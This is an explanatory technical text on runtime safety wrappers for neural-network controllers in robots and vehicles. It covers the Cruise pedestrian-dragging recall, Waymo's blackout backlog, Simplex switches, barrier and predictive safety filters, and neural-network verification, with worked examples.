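Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, submitted to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a crash in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle also hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over. It pulled the person forward before stopping again on top of them, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

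Cruise's software had misclassified the crash, according to company filings reported in The Hill's *GM recalls nearly 1,000 driverless cars after San Francisco collision*. Cruise told NHTSA that a defect in the collision detection subsystem could make a vehicle pull over when it should remain stationary, and that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the vehicle's path. The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary road testing to find reliably.

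The vehicle had already stopped and could have stayed where it was. Moving out of traffic would have been a modest improvement if the road beneath it had been clear, but it wasn't, and the move was disastrous. The vehicle decided to move based on its own interpretation of the crash, which was wrong. A safer rule would keep a vehicle stationary after any collision unless it had positive evidence that nobody was under or beside it.

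### Reducing function in steps

Many problems do not require a complete stop. *Graceful degradation* means giving up function in stages, so that a system loses only as much as the problem requires. If a robot's confidence estimates for its perception drop somewhat, it might first slow down. Halving its speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter and gives it more time to react, while still letting it continue its task. If the problem gets worse, it might keep to a smaller area or stop.

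*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a four-step ladder for robots of different kinds. In this system, a policy and conventional planners propose up to 16 short movements at a time. A learned world model ranks them, and eight fixed checks reject any that would, for example, cause a collision or exceed a joint limit. The ranking cannot override a rejection. The robot enters the ladder when no movement passes the checks.

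1. It stops, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified for every state in its operating range.
2. It tries to recover by reversing its recent motion until it reaches the last state in which some proposed movement passed the checks.
3. It plans again with more proposals, more variety among them and a shorter time horizon.
4. It asks a human to take over by remote control, and records what happened for later analysis.

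Zhong and colleagues say that the robot tries these steps in order until one succeeds. They also assume that the stop always succeeds, so a literal reading would make the last three steps pointless. It makes more sense to see the stop as the state in which the robot waits, and the other steps as ways out of it. The robot leaves this sequence when a movement passes the checks again or when a person has resolved the problem.

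The design relies heavily on the assumption about stopping. One of the eight checks accepts a movement only if the robot could still carry out the verified stop afterwards, which is the same condition that defines an implicit safe set. A wheeled robot with good brakes can meet this condition. The humanoid in Sun and colleagues' study would have failed the check in more than a quarter of the sampled moments, so it would need a different first fallback.

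The system also has a milder reduced mode. The world model can run on a separate computer, and if its ranking arrives too late or the connection fails, the robot continues with only the proposals and the fixed checks. Those checks take 14 milliseconds on the robot, whereas a full decision with the world model on board takes a median of 590 milliseconds. At one metre per second, the robot travels 1.4 centimetres in 14 milliseconds and 59 centimetres in 590, so it makes sense that the safety checks do not wait for the ranking.

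Zhong and colleagues tested several versions in simulation, each in 600 attempts at household manipulation tasks. A run counted as stuck if the robot stopped making progress.

| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Human intervention | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| Fixed checks, no ranking | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Ranking, no checks | 59% | 9% | 10% | 16% | 0% |
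| Ranking and checks | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| Random choice, with checks | 31% | 7% | 22% | 29% | 12% |

The version with checks but no ranking gives a rough idea of how much worse the robot performs in the reduced mode. Its success rate falls by seven percentage points, while its collision rate rises by only one. Collisions still occur because the checks cover only hazards in the robot's model.

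The last row shows why a collision rate means little by itself. A robot that chose at random among the permitted movements collided in 7% of attempts, compared with 9% for ranking without checks, but it completed only half as many tasks. It therefore had about 23 collisions for every 100 successes, while ranking without checks had 15. A robot that never moved would have no collisions, so Zhong and colleagues insist on reporting the frequency of fallbacks beside the collision rate. They also call for a separate figure for each step of the ladder, to distinguish a robot that briefly replans from one that keeps calling for help, although their own results give only a combined figure.

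### Waiting for a person

A human can be part of a fallback only if the plant can hold its state for longer than the human takes to respond. In Feng and colleagues' hardest trials, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of a fall. No remote operator could receive an alarm, understand the situation and act in that time. The robot first has to reach a state it can hold, which is a good reason for Zhong and colleagues to put the request for help last. They did not measure how long a person would take to answer.

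The time also depends on how many other robots are requesting help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a power cut on 20 December 2025 hit nearly a third of San Francisco and that traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. The company says that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of vehicles standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

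A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 800 vehicles each need help once every ten hours, and that each answer takes a worker one minute. On average fewer than two workers are busy, so ten are plenty. Then suppose that a power cut makes each moving vehicle ask for help once every 25 minutes. The ten workers can answer ten requests a minute, so each vehicle gets an answer only once every 80 minutes, driving for 25 of those minutes and waiting for the other 55. At any moment about 550 vehicles are standing still, even though each is following a fallback that works well for a single vehicle.

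Stopped vehicles can also make each other harder to move. Some of the taxis were blocking others, and clearing the jam might have required moving particular vehicles first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

During the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the vehicles back to its depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). The whole fleet thus entered a reduced mode and left it in stages. The company also announced an update that would let the vehicles cross dark intersections "more decisively". That should reduce requests for help, but uncertainty in the software triggered each of those requests. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that fewer human interventions may save money, but withholding help that a robot needs can make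 it less safe. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that such fleets could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and communications as well as traffic lights, so both pulling over and calling for help might fail.

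### Returning control

Once the danger has passed, the wrapper needs a rule for returning control to the network. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two designs. An *unlatched* wrapper returns control as soon as the condition that triggered it ends. A *latched* wrapper keeps control until the plant meets a separate release condition, such as reaching a particular state, following the fallback for a fixed time, or receiving permission from a person. Auto GCAS is latched until the aircraft is on a path that clears the ground. The balancing policy in Feng and colleagues' study keeps control until the robot is standing still.

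Unlatched switching can produce *chatter*, a rapid alternation between the two controllers. Consider again the vehicle driving towards a wall, and suppose that its wrapper assumes braking at a rate of 0.8 although the brakes actually deliver 1. The boundary of the assumed safe set is where

$$h = 2d - \frac{v^2}{0.8}$$

equals zero. Full braking raises $h$ at a rate of $0.5v$, while accelerating at 1 lowers it at a rate of $4.5v$. Let the speed be 3, let the network keep asking for acceleration, and let the wrapper check $h$ every 0.02 time units, with its trigger slightly inside the boundary. One step of acceleration lowers $h$ by 0.27, and the vehicle then has to brake for about nine steps to regain it. At this speed it changes from full acceleration to full braking and back about five times per unit of time. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other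 components and make the ride unpleasant.

The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means setting the release level well above the trigger level. Suppose the wrapper returns control only when $h$ has risen by 1.5. The vehicle then brakes for about 1.3 time units and slows to 1.7 before the network can accelerate again. The network soon triggers the wrapper again, at a speed of 1.9. This time the vehicle stops when $h$ has risen by only 0.92, short of the release level. The chatter is gone, but the vehicle will stay there indefinitely unless the designer adds another way for it to start moving again, such as a new plan that leads away from the wall. Hobbs and colleagues mention blending the two commands near the boundary as an alternative to hysteresis.

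*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) combines several such rules for robot arms. When a predictor's estimate of the probability that the current attempt will fail reaches a threshold, set between 0.90 and 0.99 depending on the policy, the controller pauses the policy and moves the arm back along its recent path. In one variant, the retreat continues until the probability falls below a second, lower threshold, subject to a minimum and maximum length. After the retreat, the controller must wait a set number of steps before retreating again, and it can retreat only a limited number of times in one attempt.

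The retreat reverses the movements the arm made rather than the commands it received, because reversing a command that an obstacle had blocked would move the arm to the wrong place. It can't undo every effect of those movements. If the robot has knocked over a cup, the cup stays on its side, and the arm may touch it again on the way back. On a set of long simulated tasks, the method cut the failure rates of three policies by 19%, 30% and 48%. These are failures to complete a task, so the result supports backtracking as a way to resume work but doesn't show that the retreat itself is safe.

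Landeg and Tambe also show when an intervention is worth making. Let $S$ and $F$ be the shares of attempts that succeed and fail without help. If the controller rescues a fraction $c$ of the failures and spoils a fraction $b$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

$$cF - bS.$$

On one set of short tasks, the policy π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure. A fallback that spoiled just 1% of those successes would have caused more failures than it could prevent. A good policy therefore needs either a monitor threshold that rarely triggers the fallback without cause, or a fallback that does little harm when triggered unnecessarily.

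Even with hysteresis and cooldowns, control returns to the same network that failed, with the same weights, and it may well repeat the mistake if the scene has hardly changed. The cap on retreats limits these repeats. A few failed attempts are good evidence that trying again will not help, so the robot should then stop in a state it can hold and ask a person for help.

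## Deciding when to override the controller

In every control cycle, often many times a second, the wrapper must pass on, change or replace the network's command. It has to intervene early enough for the fallback to prevent harm, but not so early that the network gets little done. Four well-known rules base this decision on the plant's state, a model of the plant and the proposed command. None of them requires information about how the network computed that command.

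The vehicle driving towards a wall shows how they differ. Suppose the wall is at position 0, the vehicle is at −8, and the command $u$, its acceleration towards the wall, ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1. As before, an approaching vehicle is in the safe set when $h = 2d - v^2$ is at least zero. Here $d = 8$, so $h = 16 - v^2$.

### The Simplex switch

In each cycle, a Simplex switch predicts the state that the network's command would produce by the next cycle. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

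Suppose the vehicle is approaching at a speed of 3.9 and the network outputs a command of 1 for the next 0.2 seconds. Initially $h = 16 - 15.21 = 0.79$, so the vehicle is safe. The command would take it to position −7.2 at a speed of 4.1, where $h = 14.4 - 16.81 = -2.41$ and even full braking could not prevent a collision. The switch therefore rejects the command and brakes fully. After 0.2 seconds the vehicle is at −7.24 with a speed of 3.7, and $h$ is still 0.79. If it keeps braking, it stops about 0.4 short of the wall.

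Engineers have to prove beforehand that the fallback keeps the plant in the safe set, starting from any state in it. The plant then stays in the set because, in every cycle, either the switch has checked that the network's command leads to a state in the set or the fallback acts and keeps the plant there. If the model includes disturbances, the switch has to compute every state the plant could reach in one cycle and reject the command if any of them is outside the set.

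The switch passes the network's commands through unchanged until the last possible cycle, then replaces them with full braking. At position −8, it would allow full acceleration at speeds up to 3.61. At 3.9, a command of about −0.49 would have been enough to keep the vehicle in the safe set for one more cycle, but the switch brakes fully because that is its only alternative to the network's command.

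A plant with several hazards may need several switches, and their fallbacks can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, the boundary of the area where it is allowed to fly. One modular design deals with the most urgent violation first, so the aircraft may cross the geofence while avoiding the ground. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes much more time and money to develop.

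### Checking a plan instead of proving the fallback

The proof about the fallback is often the hardest part of a Simplex design, and it may not be feasible when the fallback is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with a check during operation. Each cycle has four steps.

1. The network proposes a command.
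2. An unverified backup planner builds a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one.
3. A checker simulates the whole sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the plant breaks no rule along the way and ends in a state from which repeating the last command is safe forever.
4. If the checker accepts, the wrapper stores the sequence and sends its first command. If the checker rejects the sequence or runs out of time, the wrapper sends the next command from the last sequence it accepted.

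The wrapper always holds a plan that it has already checked, so the plant stays safe even if the network and the planner both fail. Engineers only have to prove that the checker never accepts an unsafe plan and supply one safe plan to start with. A bad planner makes the wrapper override the network more often, but it doesn't make the plant less safe. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the wrapper never overrides the network if each of the network's commands leaves a safe plan available, the planner always finds one and the checker always recognises it as safe.

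In simulated tests of the design, robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. With seven robots, the planner produced an unsafe sequence at step 11, and the wrapper avoided a collision by following the stored sequence instead. With twelve robots, the checker rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All twelve still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units (the required minimum was 1.7).

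A harder test used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup planner used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, so larger groups were well beyond the system's intended use. The starting plan had every aircraft circle clockwise forever. Mehmood and colleagues compared using the networks directly with using black-box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

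| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks used directly | Closest distance, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

Both versions kept four aircraft safe, but the direct version pushed them much further off course than necessary. Fifteen aircraft ended up flying in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

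The rule allows anything up to the limit, so the half-foot margin in the last row is expected. But the checker treated the F-16 model as exact, and a real aircraft would differ from it by far more than half a foot. A designer would have to add that error to the 1,500 feet or compute all the states the aircraft could reach. Mehmood and colleagues computed the reachable states for the seven robots, whose equations are linear, in about 2 milliseconds. These sets of states grow along the plan because its commands are fixed in advance and don't correct errors.

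Computing time also limits the method. The wrapper made a decision every 2 seconds, and a laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating the next minute of flight would take about 1 second for one aircraft but about 16 seconds for fifteen simulated one after another. A late check would not endanger the aircraft, but they would follow the stored plan instead of the network's commands until the check finished.

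### The control barrier function filter

A barrier filter changes the command gradually instead of waiting for the last cycle. It limits how fast the plant may use up its remaining room, which $h$ measures:

$$\dot h + \gamma h \ge 0.$$

This condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the boundary, where $h$ is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. Even if $h$ always falls at the fastest permitted rate, it shrinks as $e^{-\gamma t}$ and never reaches zero. If some command can always satisfy the condition, $h$ is called a *control barrier function*.

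For the vehicle, $\dot h = -2v(1 + u)$, so while it approaches the wall the condition becomes

$$u \le \frac{\gamma h}{2v} - 1.$$

At a speed of 2, $h = 16 - 4 = 12$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the limit is $0.5 \times 12/4 - 1 = 0.5$. If the network requests 1, the filter sends 0.5, and if it requests 0.3, the filter sends 0.3. When a plant has several actuators, the filter searches for the nearest permitted command,

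$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \gamma h(x) \ge 0.$$

A computer can solve this quickly if the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does for many robots and vehicles.

Engineers have to prove that every state in the safe set has an available command that satisfies the condition. For the vehicle this is easy, because full braking makes $\dot h$ zero and $\gamma h$ is never negative inside the set. A careless choice of $h$ can make the filter useless. For example, if $h$ were the distance to the wall, then $\dot h = -v$, which does not contain $u$, so changing the command would not help satisfy the condition. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty of the method is finding a large set in which every state has a suitable command. However, the basic version does not need a fallback to define its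 safe set.

The constant $\gamma$ determines how early the filter acts. The table shows the command that reaches the vehicle at position −8 when the network outputs 1.

| Speed | Simplex switch | Barrier filter, γ = 0.5 | Barrier filter, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.42 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1 | −0.73 | 0.07 |
| 3.9 | −1 | −0.95 | −0.80 |

Designers often call barrier filters minimally invasive because they make the smallest change to the command that satisfies the barrier condition. They can still intervene earlier than a switch. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the filter already brakes at a speed of 3, where the switch would still allow full acceleration. The filter changes the command smoothly, which avoids the rapid switching that an unlatched Simplex wrapper can produce. Comparing the two on this problem, Hobbs and colleagues found that both kept the vehicle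 within similar regions and that the barrier filters were slightly more cautious.

### The predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter also changes the command as little as it can, but it looks for a complete escape plan in every cycle. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set this up as a search over the next $N$ commands:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_{\text{des}} - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in C_{\text{constraint}},\quad x_N \in C_{\text{backup}}.$$

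Here $f$ predicts the next state, and every $u_i$ must be within the actuators' limits. The filter sends only $u_0$ and repeats the search in the next cycle. If a safe plan can start with the network's command, $u_0$ equals that command. If the search fails, the rest of the previous plan is still valid, so the filter searches again with a shorter horizon. In the worst case, it follows the old plan into the backup set, where a simple controller takes over.

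If the plan is long enough to include the stop, such a filter would send about −0.49 for the vehicle at a speed of 3.9, the command closest to the request that still leaves room to stop. If the backup set contained only stopped vehicles and the plan covered 2 seconds, braking could remove at most 2 units of speed, so the filter would hold the vehicle below that speed even far from the wall. A longer plan or a larger backup set gives the network more freedom, but the longer plan takes more computation in every cycle and the larger set requires more proof beforehand.

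Besides the backup set, engineers need a bound on the model's error and a proof that feedback can correct small deviations from the plan. The filter then tightens the constraints for states further into the future. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated this in a simulation where a controller had to learn to swing a pendulum upright, to 180 degrees, without passing 185. With their settings, the allowed range shrinks by 2% at the first predicted step and by about 38% at the twentieth. The controller learned the movement in eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of data, and kept the pendulum within its limits, whereas the same learning method without the filter violated them. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

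The theorem guarantees, with at least a chosen probability, that the filter keeps the plant within its limits for all time if the model error is small enough. For the pendulum, however, the amount of tightening was chosen by running simulations. The demonstration therefore supports the method but doesn't show that the theorem's conditions are practical to verify.

A plant can also satisfy every constraint and still behave badly. For example, a car with a lane-keeping filter could weave from one edge of its lane to the other. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, add a condition to the search that requires a measure of the plant's predicted deviation from its target to decrease over time. They prove that the plant then converges to the target whatever commands the network sends, though the condition also restricts which commands the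 network can use.

### What the guarantees assume

Each of these proofs covers every command the network could send, because the rule checks each command against the plant model and can refuse it. Engineers can therefore replace the network without repeating the proof.

The proofs assume that the plant starts in the safe set or with a safe plan, that the plant model is correct, and that the estimate of the plant's state is accurate. Errors in the braking rate or the measured distance shrink the set of speeds that are actually safe, as the earlier vehicle calculations showed. Timing and actuator limits matter just as much.

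Suppose the vehicle is at position −8 and moving at 3.6. The Simplex switch permits a command of 1, because $h$ will still be 0.08 after 0.2 seconds. If the next decision comes 0.1 seconds late, the vehicle accelerates for 0.3 seconds and $h$ falls to −1.46. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at a speed of about 1.2. An overloaded processor could cause such a delay without any fault in the network, the model or the brakes.

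A barrier filter has a related problem, because its proof assumes the command can change continuously. At a speed of 3.9 with $\gamma = 10$, the filter permits a command of about 0.01. If the computer holds that command for 0.2 seconds, $h$ goes from 0.79 to −0.79. A designer can avoid this by using a smaller $\gamma$ or updating the command more often.

The rule also has to stay within the actuators' limits. If something pushes the vehicle just outside the safe set, to $h = -0.5$ at a speed of 4, the barrier condition with $\gamma = 0.5$ requires a command of −1.03. The brakes cannot provide it, so the search for a permitted command fails. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases, although at that point it can only reduce the speed of the impact.

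### Retraining the network while the fallback is in control

While the fallback is in control, *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the network to keep it from repeating the mistake that triggered the switch. The network still proposes commands, but they don't reach the plant. The wrapper simulates the effect of each command and uses the result for reinforcement learning, in which the network adjusts its weights to earn more reward. A command that would have triggered the switch earns a large penalty.

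Phan and colleagues describe two conditions for returning control to the network. The wrapper can simulate the retrained network for a number of steps and check that it would not trigger the switch again, or it can wait until the plant is well away from the switching boundary. They used the second condition for a small simulated rover that had to reach a target among twelve obstacles. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

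The switch triggered in 456 of 10,000 runs. The fallback was in control for 70,974 steps, each producing one update to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested several versions of the network without the wrapper, using the same 1,000 starting positions for each and ending a run when the switch would have triggered.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
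|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have triggered the switch | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

The final network was safer and more successful, and 3 million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates. For much of the retraining, though, the network triggered the switch less often but ran out of time more often. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much the retraining would help elsewhere.

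A second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin can't be removed from the body, so the fallback can only turn the pump off, and must do so before the patient has had too much. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The switch triggered in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the wrapper, all 1,000 runs with the original network reached a state that the fallback could not recover from, and none with the retrained network did.

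A wrapper that hides a network's mistakes during training can leave the network dependent on the wrapper. For an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared their penalty-based training with a method that replaced each unsafe command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. With two different learning algorithms, every one of 1,000 test runs of the networks trained on replacements included a command that should have triggered the switch. The networks trained with the penalty issued no such commands.

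Retraining does not affect the switch's guarantee, but after each update engineers would have to recheck any proof about the network's outputs and any probe fitted to its activations.

### Filters that are themselves neural networks

All of these rules are hard to apply when the wrapper has only a camera image to work from. Researchers then train a network to judge which states and commands are safe, as they did for the filter that kept Skittles in their bag, so the wrapper itself contains a network that nobody has verified.

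Tabbara and Sibai (2024), in *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, say that such filters cannot currently be formally verified, and test whether several filters together make fewer mistakes than one. They used DeepAccident, a set of simulated driving scenes with about 57,000 frames from six cameras on the car. They built filters on two existing vision models with three training methods, and combined their outputs by averaging, by majority vote, or by consulting a third model when two disagreed.

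How the filters are combined affects how easily the wrapper can choose a safe command. Averaging several linear barrier conditions gives another linear condition, so the search for the nearest permitted command remains fast. A majority vote does not give a linear condition, so the exact search becomes too slow for real-time use. As a shortcut, Tabbara and Sibai suggest applying only the conditions of the filters that flagged the command as unsafe.

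They report that diverse ensembles classified states and commands more accurately than individual filters. This is useful evidence, but the ensembles classified recorded scenes and did not drive a car. The labels also make the task easier than real filtering. In the five frames before a crash, they count the commands as unsafe but the states as safe, although by then braking probably could no longer help some of those cars. Filters trained on the same scenes may also all miss a hazard absent from them, in which case adding more such filters would not help.

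An alternative is to let the filter become more cautious when its own predictions turn out to be wrong. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, replace the usual fixed switching threshold with one that changes during operation. After each step, their filter, ACoFi, compares its earlier estimate with a new one based on the next observation. It records an error if the earlier estimate was too optimistic by more than the current margin, and updates a number $\alpha_t$:

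$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate that the designer will accept, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a larger margin. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, one error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and each correct step raises it by 0.005, so it takes nine correct steps to cancel one error. After enough errors the margin becomes infinite and the fallback takes over.

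Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on two simulated driving tasks and reported fewer safety violations than with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data. They also proved that the share of steps with an error approaches $\alpha$ over time, whatever policy the filter guards. Convergence can be slow. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1 in the example above, the bound allows errors in up to 29% of the first 100 steps and 12% of the first 1,000, and nothing prevents these errors from occurring consecutively when they would do the most harm.

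Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and do not claim that the fallback itself is safe. The errors counted in the theorem are differences between two estimates from the same learned filter, so if the filter misses an obstacle in two consecutive images, the estimates agree and no error is counted.

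## Proving what the network does over part of its range

A rule that works for any network has to allow for the worst possible command, even if the network would never send it. For the vehicle with delayed brakes, a proof that the network never accelerates near the wall would allow a higher speed. Programs called *verifiers* search for such proofs. The user supplies the network's weights, a region of inputs and a property the output should have. The verifier proves the property for every input in the region, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or stops without an answer.

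### Bounding the output over a region

Consider a tiny controller with one input, $x$, and the command

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ replaces a negative number with zero. Each ReLU is one unit of the network. Suppose that $x$ can be anything between 0 and 2 and that the command must not exceed 1.5. Testing a thousand values of $x$ would leave gaps between them, so a verifier calculates with whole ranges.

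The simplest calculation bounds each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 2. Since $x - 1$ lies between −1 and 1, the second unit lies between 0 and 1. The command is therefore at least $0 - 1 = -1$ and at most $2 - 0 = 2$. These bounds are correct, but 2 is above the limit, so they neither certify the region nor show that the network breaks the limit.

The calculation did not account for both units sharing the same $x$. A command of 2 would need $x = 2$ in the first unit and $x \le 1$ in the second. If $x$ is at most 1, the second unit is zero and $u = x$. If $x$ is at least 1, then $u = x - (x - 1) = 1$. The true range is 0 to 1, which certifies the region.

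This argument treats the second unit's "off" and "on" states as separate cases, and each case is easy. However, $n$ units can produce up to $2^n$ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Modern tools avoid many of the cases by keeping each bound as a straight line in $x$ instead of a single number. For $x$ between 0 and 2, the second unit satisfies

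$$\alpha(x - 1) \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \;\le\; \tfrac{x}{2} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

and the first unit is just $x$. Subtracting gives

$$\tfrac{x}{2} \;\le\; u \;\le\; x - \alpha(x-1).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the upper bound still reaches 2, but with $\alpha = 1$ it is exactly 1. A tool that searches for the best $\alpha$ finds the true range without splitting. If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits a unit or the input region and tries again on each part.

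### What verifiers can handle

Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises a weak or strong turn to either side, or reports "clear of conflict". Its original lookup table took more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified flight hardware, so its developers explored replacing it with 45 small networks that fit in less than 3 megabytes. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds.

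Splitting all 300 units would produce $2^{300}$ cases. Katz and colleagues let the calculated values violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repaired them one at a time, and split a unit only after repeated repairs. They proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead within given ranges. For another property they found a counterexample, an input for which a network's output differed from the table's. Checking one property took about 110 hours of computing across 41 networks, and the checks on four more networks timed out. The method was still a large advance on earlier specialised tools, which could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units.

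The same networks remain a benchmark in the field's yearly competition, but tools now get just under two minutes for each problem. The competition has also grown. It had 16 benchmarks in the main track in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 edition had 24. The 2026 problems varied widely in size (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

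| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Region to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a stability measure | 275 | 6 | Ring-shaped sets of states |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every value of one image |
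| Larger image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072–9,408 | Small changes to one image |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image |

The table lists problems that researchers proposed for the competition, which the tools didn't necessarily solve. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That left 209 unsolved, so it must have solved at least 191 of the 400 problems involving the classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The totals don't show whether it proved anything about VGG16, which accounted for only 18 problems.

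The difficulty of verification depends as much on the size of the region as on the number of parameters. One benchmark tests whether an indoor object classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's camera moves much further between frames. The control networks in the first rows have few inputs, so a verifier can attempt to cover all the states in which they will operate.

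Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. In another benchmark, a network trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 in each colour value classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could certify its answers for 66.0%. For changes of 8/255, the figures for the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. One benchmark contains hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs, and the organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that another program can check. Any proof used to justify relaxing a wrapper should be checkable in the same way.

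### Following the network and the plant together

A plant can become unsafe even when every command the network gives is proved correct. Suppose a verifier proves that the network brakes fully whenever the wall is less than 2 away. A vehicle that reaches distance 2 at a speed of 3 will still hit the wall at a speed of about 2.2, despite braking fully. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) therefore distinguishes verifying a network from verifying a control system, where the specification concerns the states of the plant.

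*Closed-loop verification* addresses the second problem. It starts with a set of possible states $X_0$, bounds the network's commands over that set, and uses the plant model to find a set containing every possible next state:

$$X_{k+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, N(x)) : x \in X_k \,\}.$$

Here $N(x)$ is the network's command and $f$ predicts the next state. The system is safe over the period covered if none of these sets contains a state that breaks a rule.

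Loose bounds are a bigger problem here because each step starts from the previous step's result. Suppose a plant's next state is $x + u$ and the network outputs $u = -x/2$. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, its true range halves at every step. A verifier that bounds $u$ separately from $x$ gets a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for $u$, and so −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, its bound on $|x|$ is about 58, while the true bound is about 0.001, so it cannot prove that the controller drives the state toward zero.

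Another approach is to prove a statement about a single step that also applies to every later step. Engineers choose a function $h$ and use the verifier to check that whenever $h(x) \ge 0$, the network's command leads to a state where $h$ is still at least zero. This property is forward invariance under the network's own control. The safety certificates in the table are of this kind.

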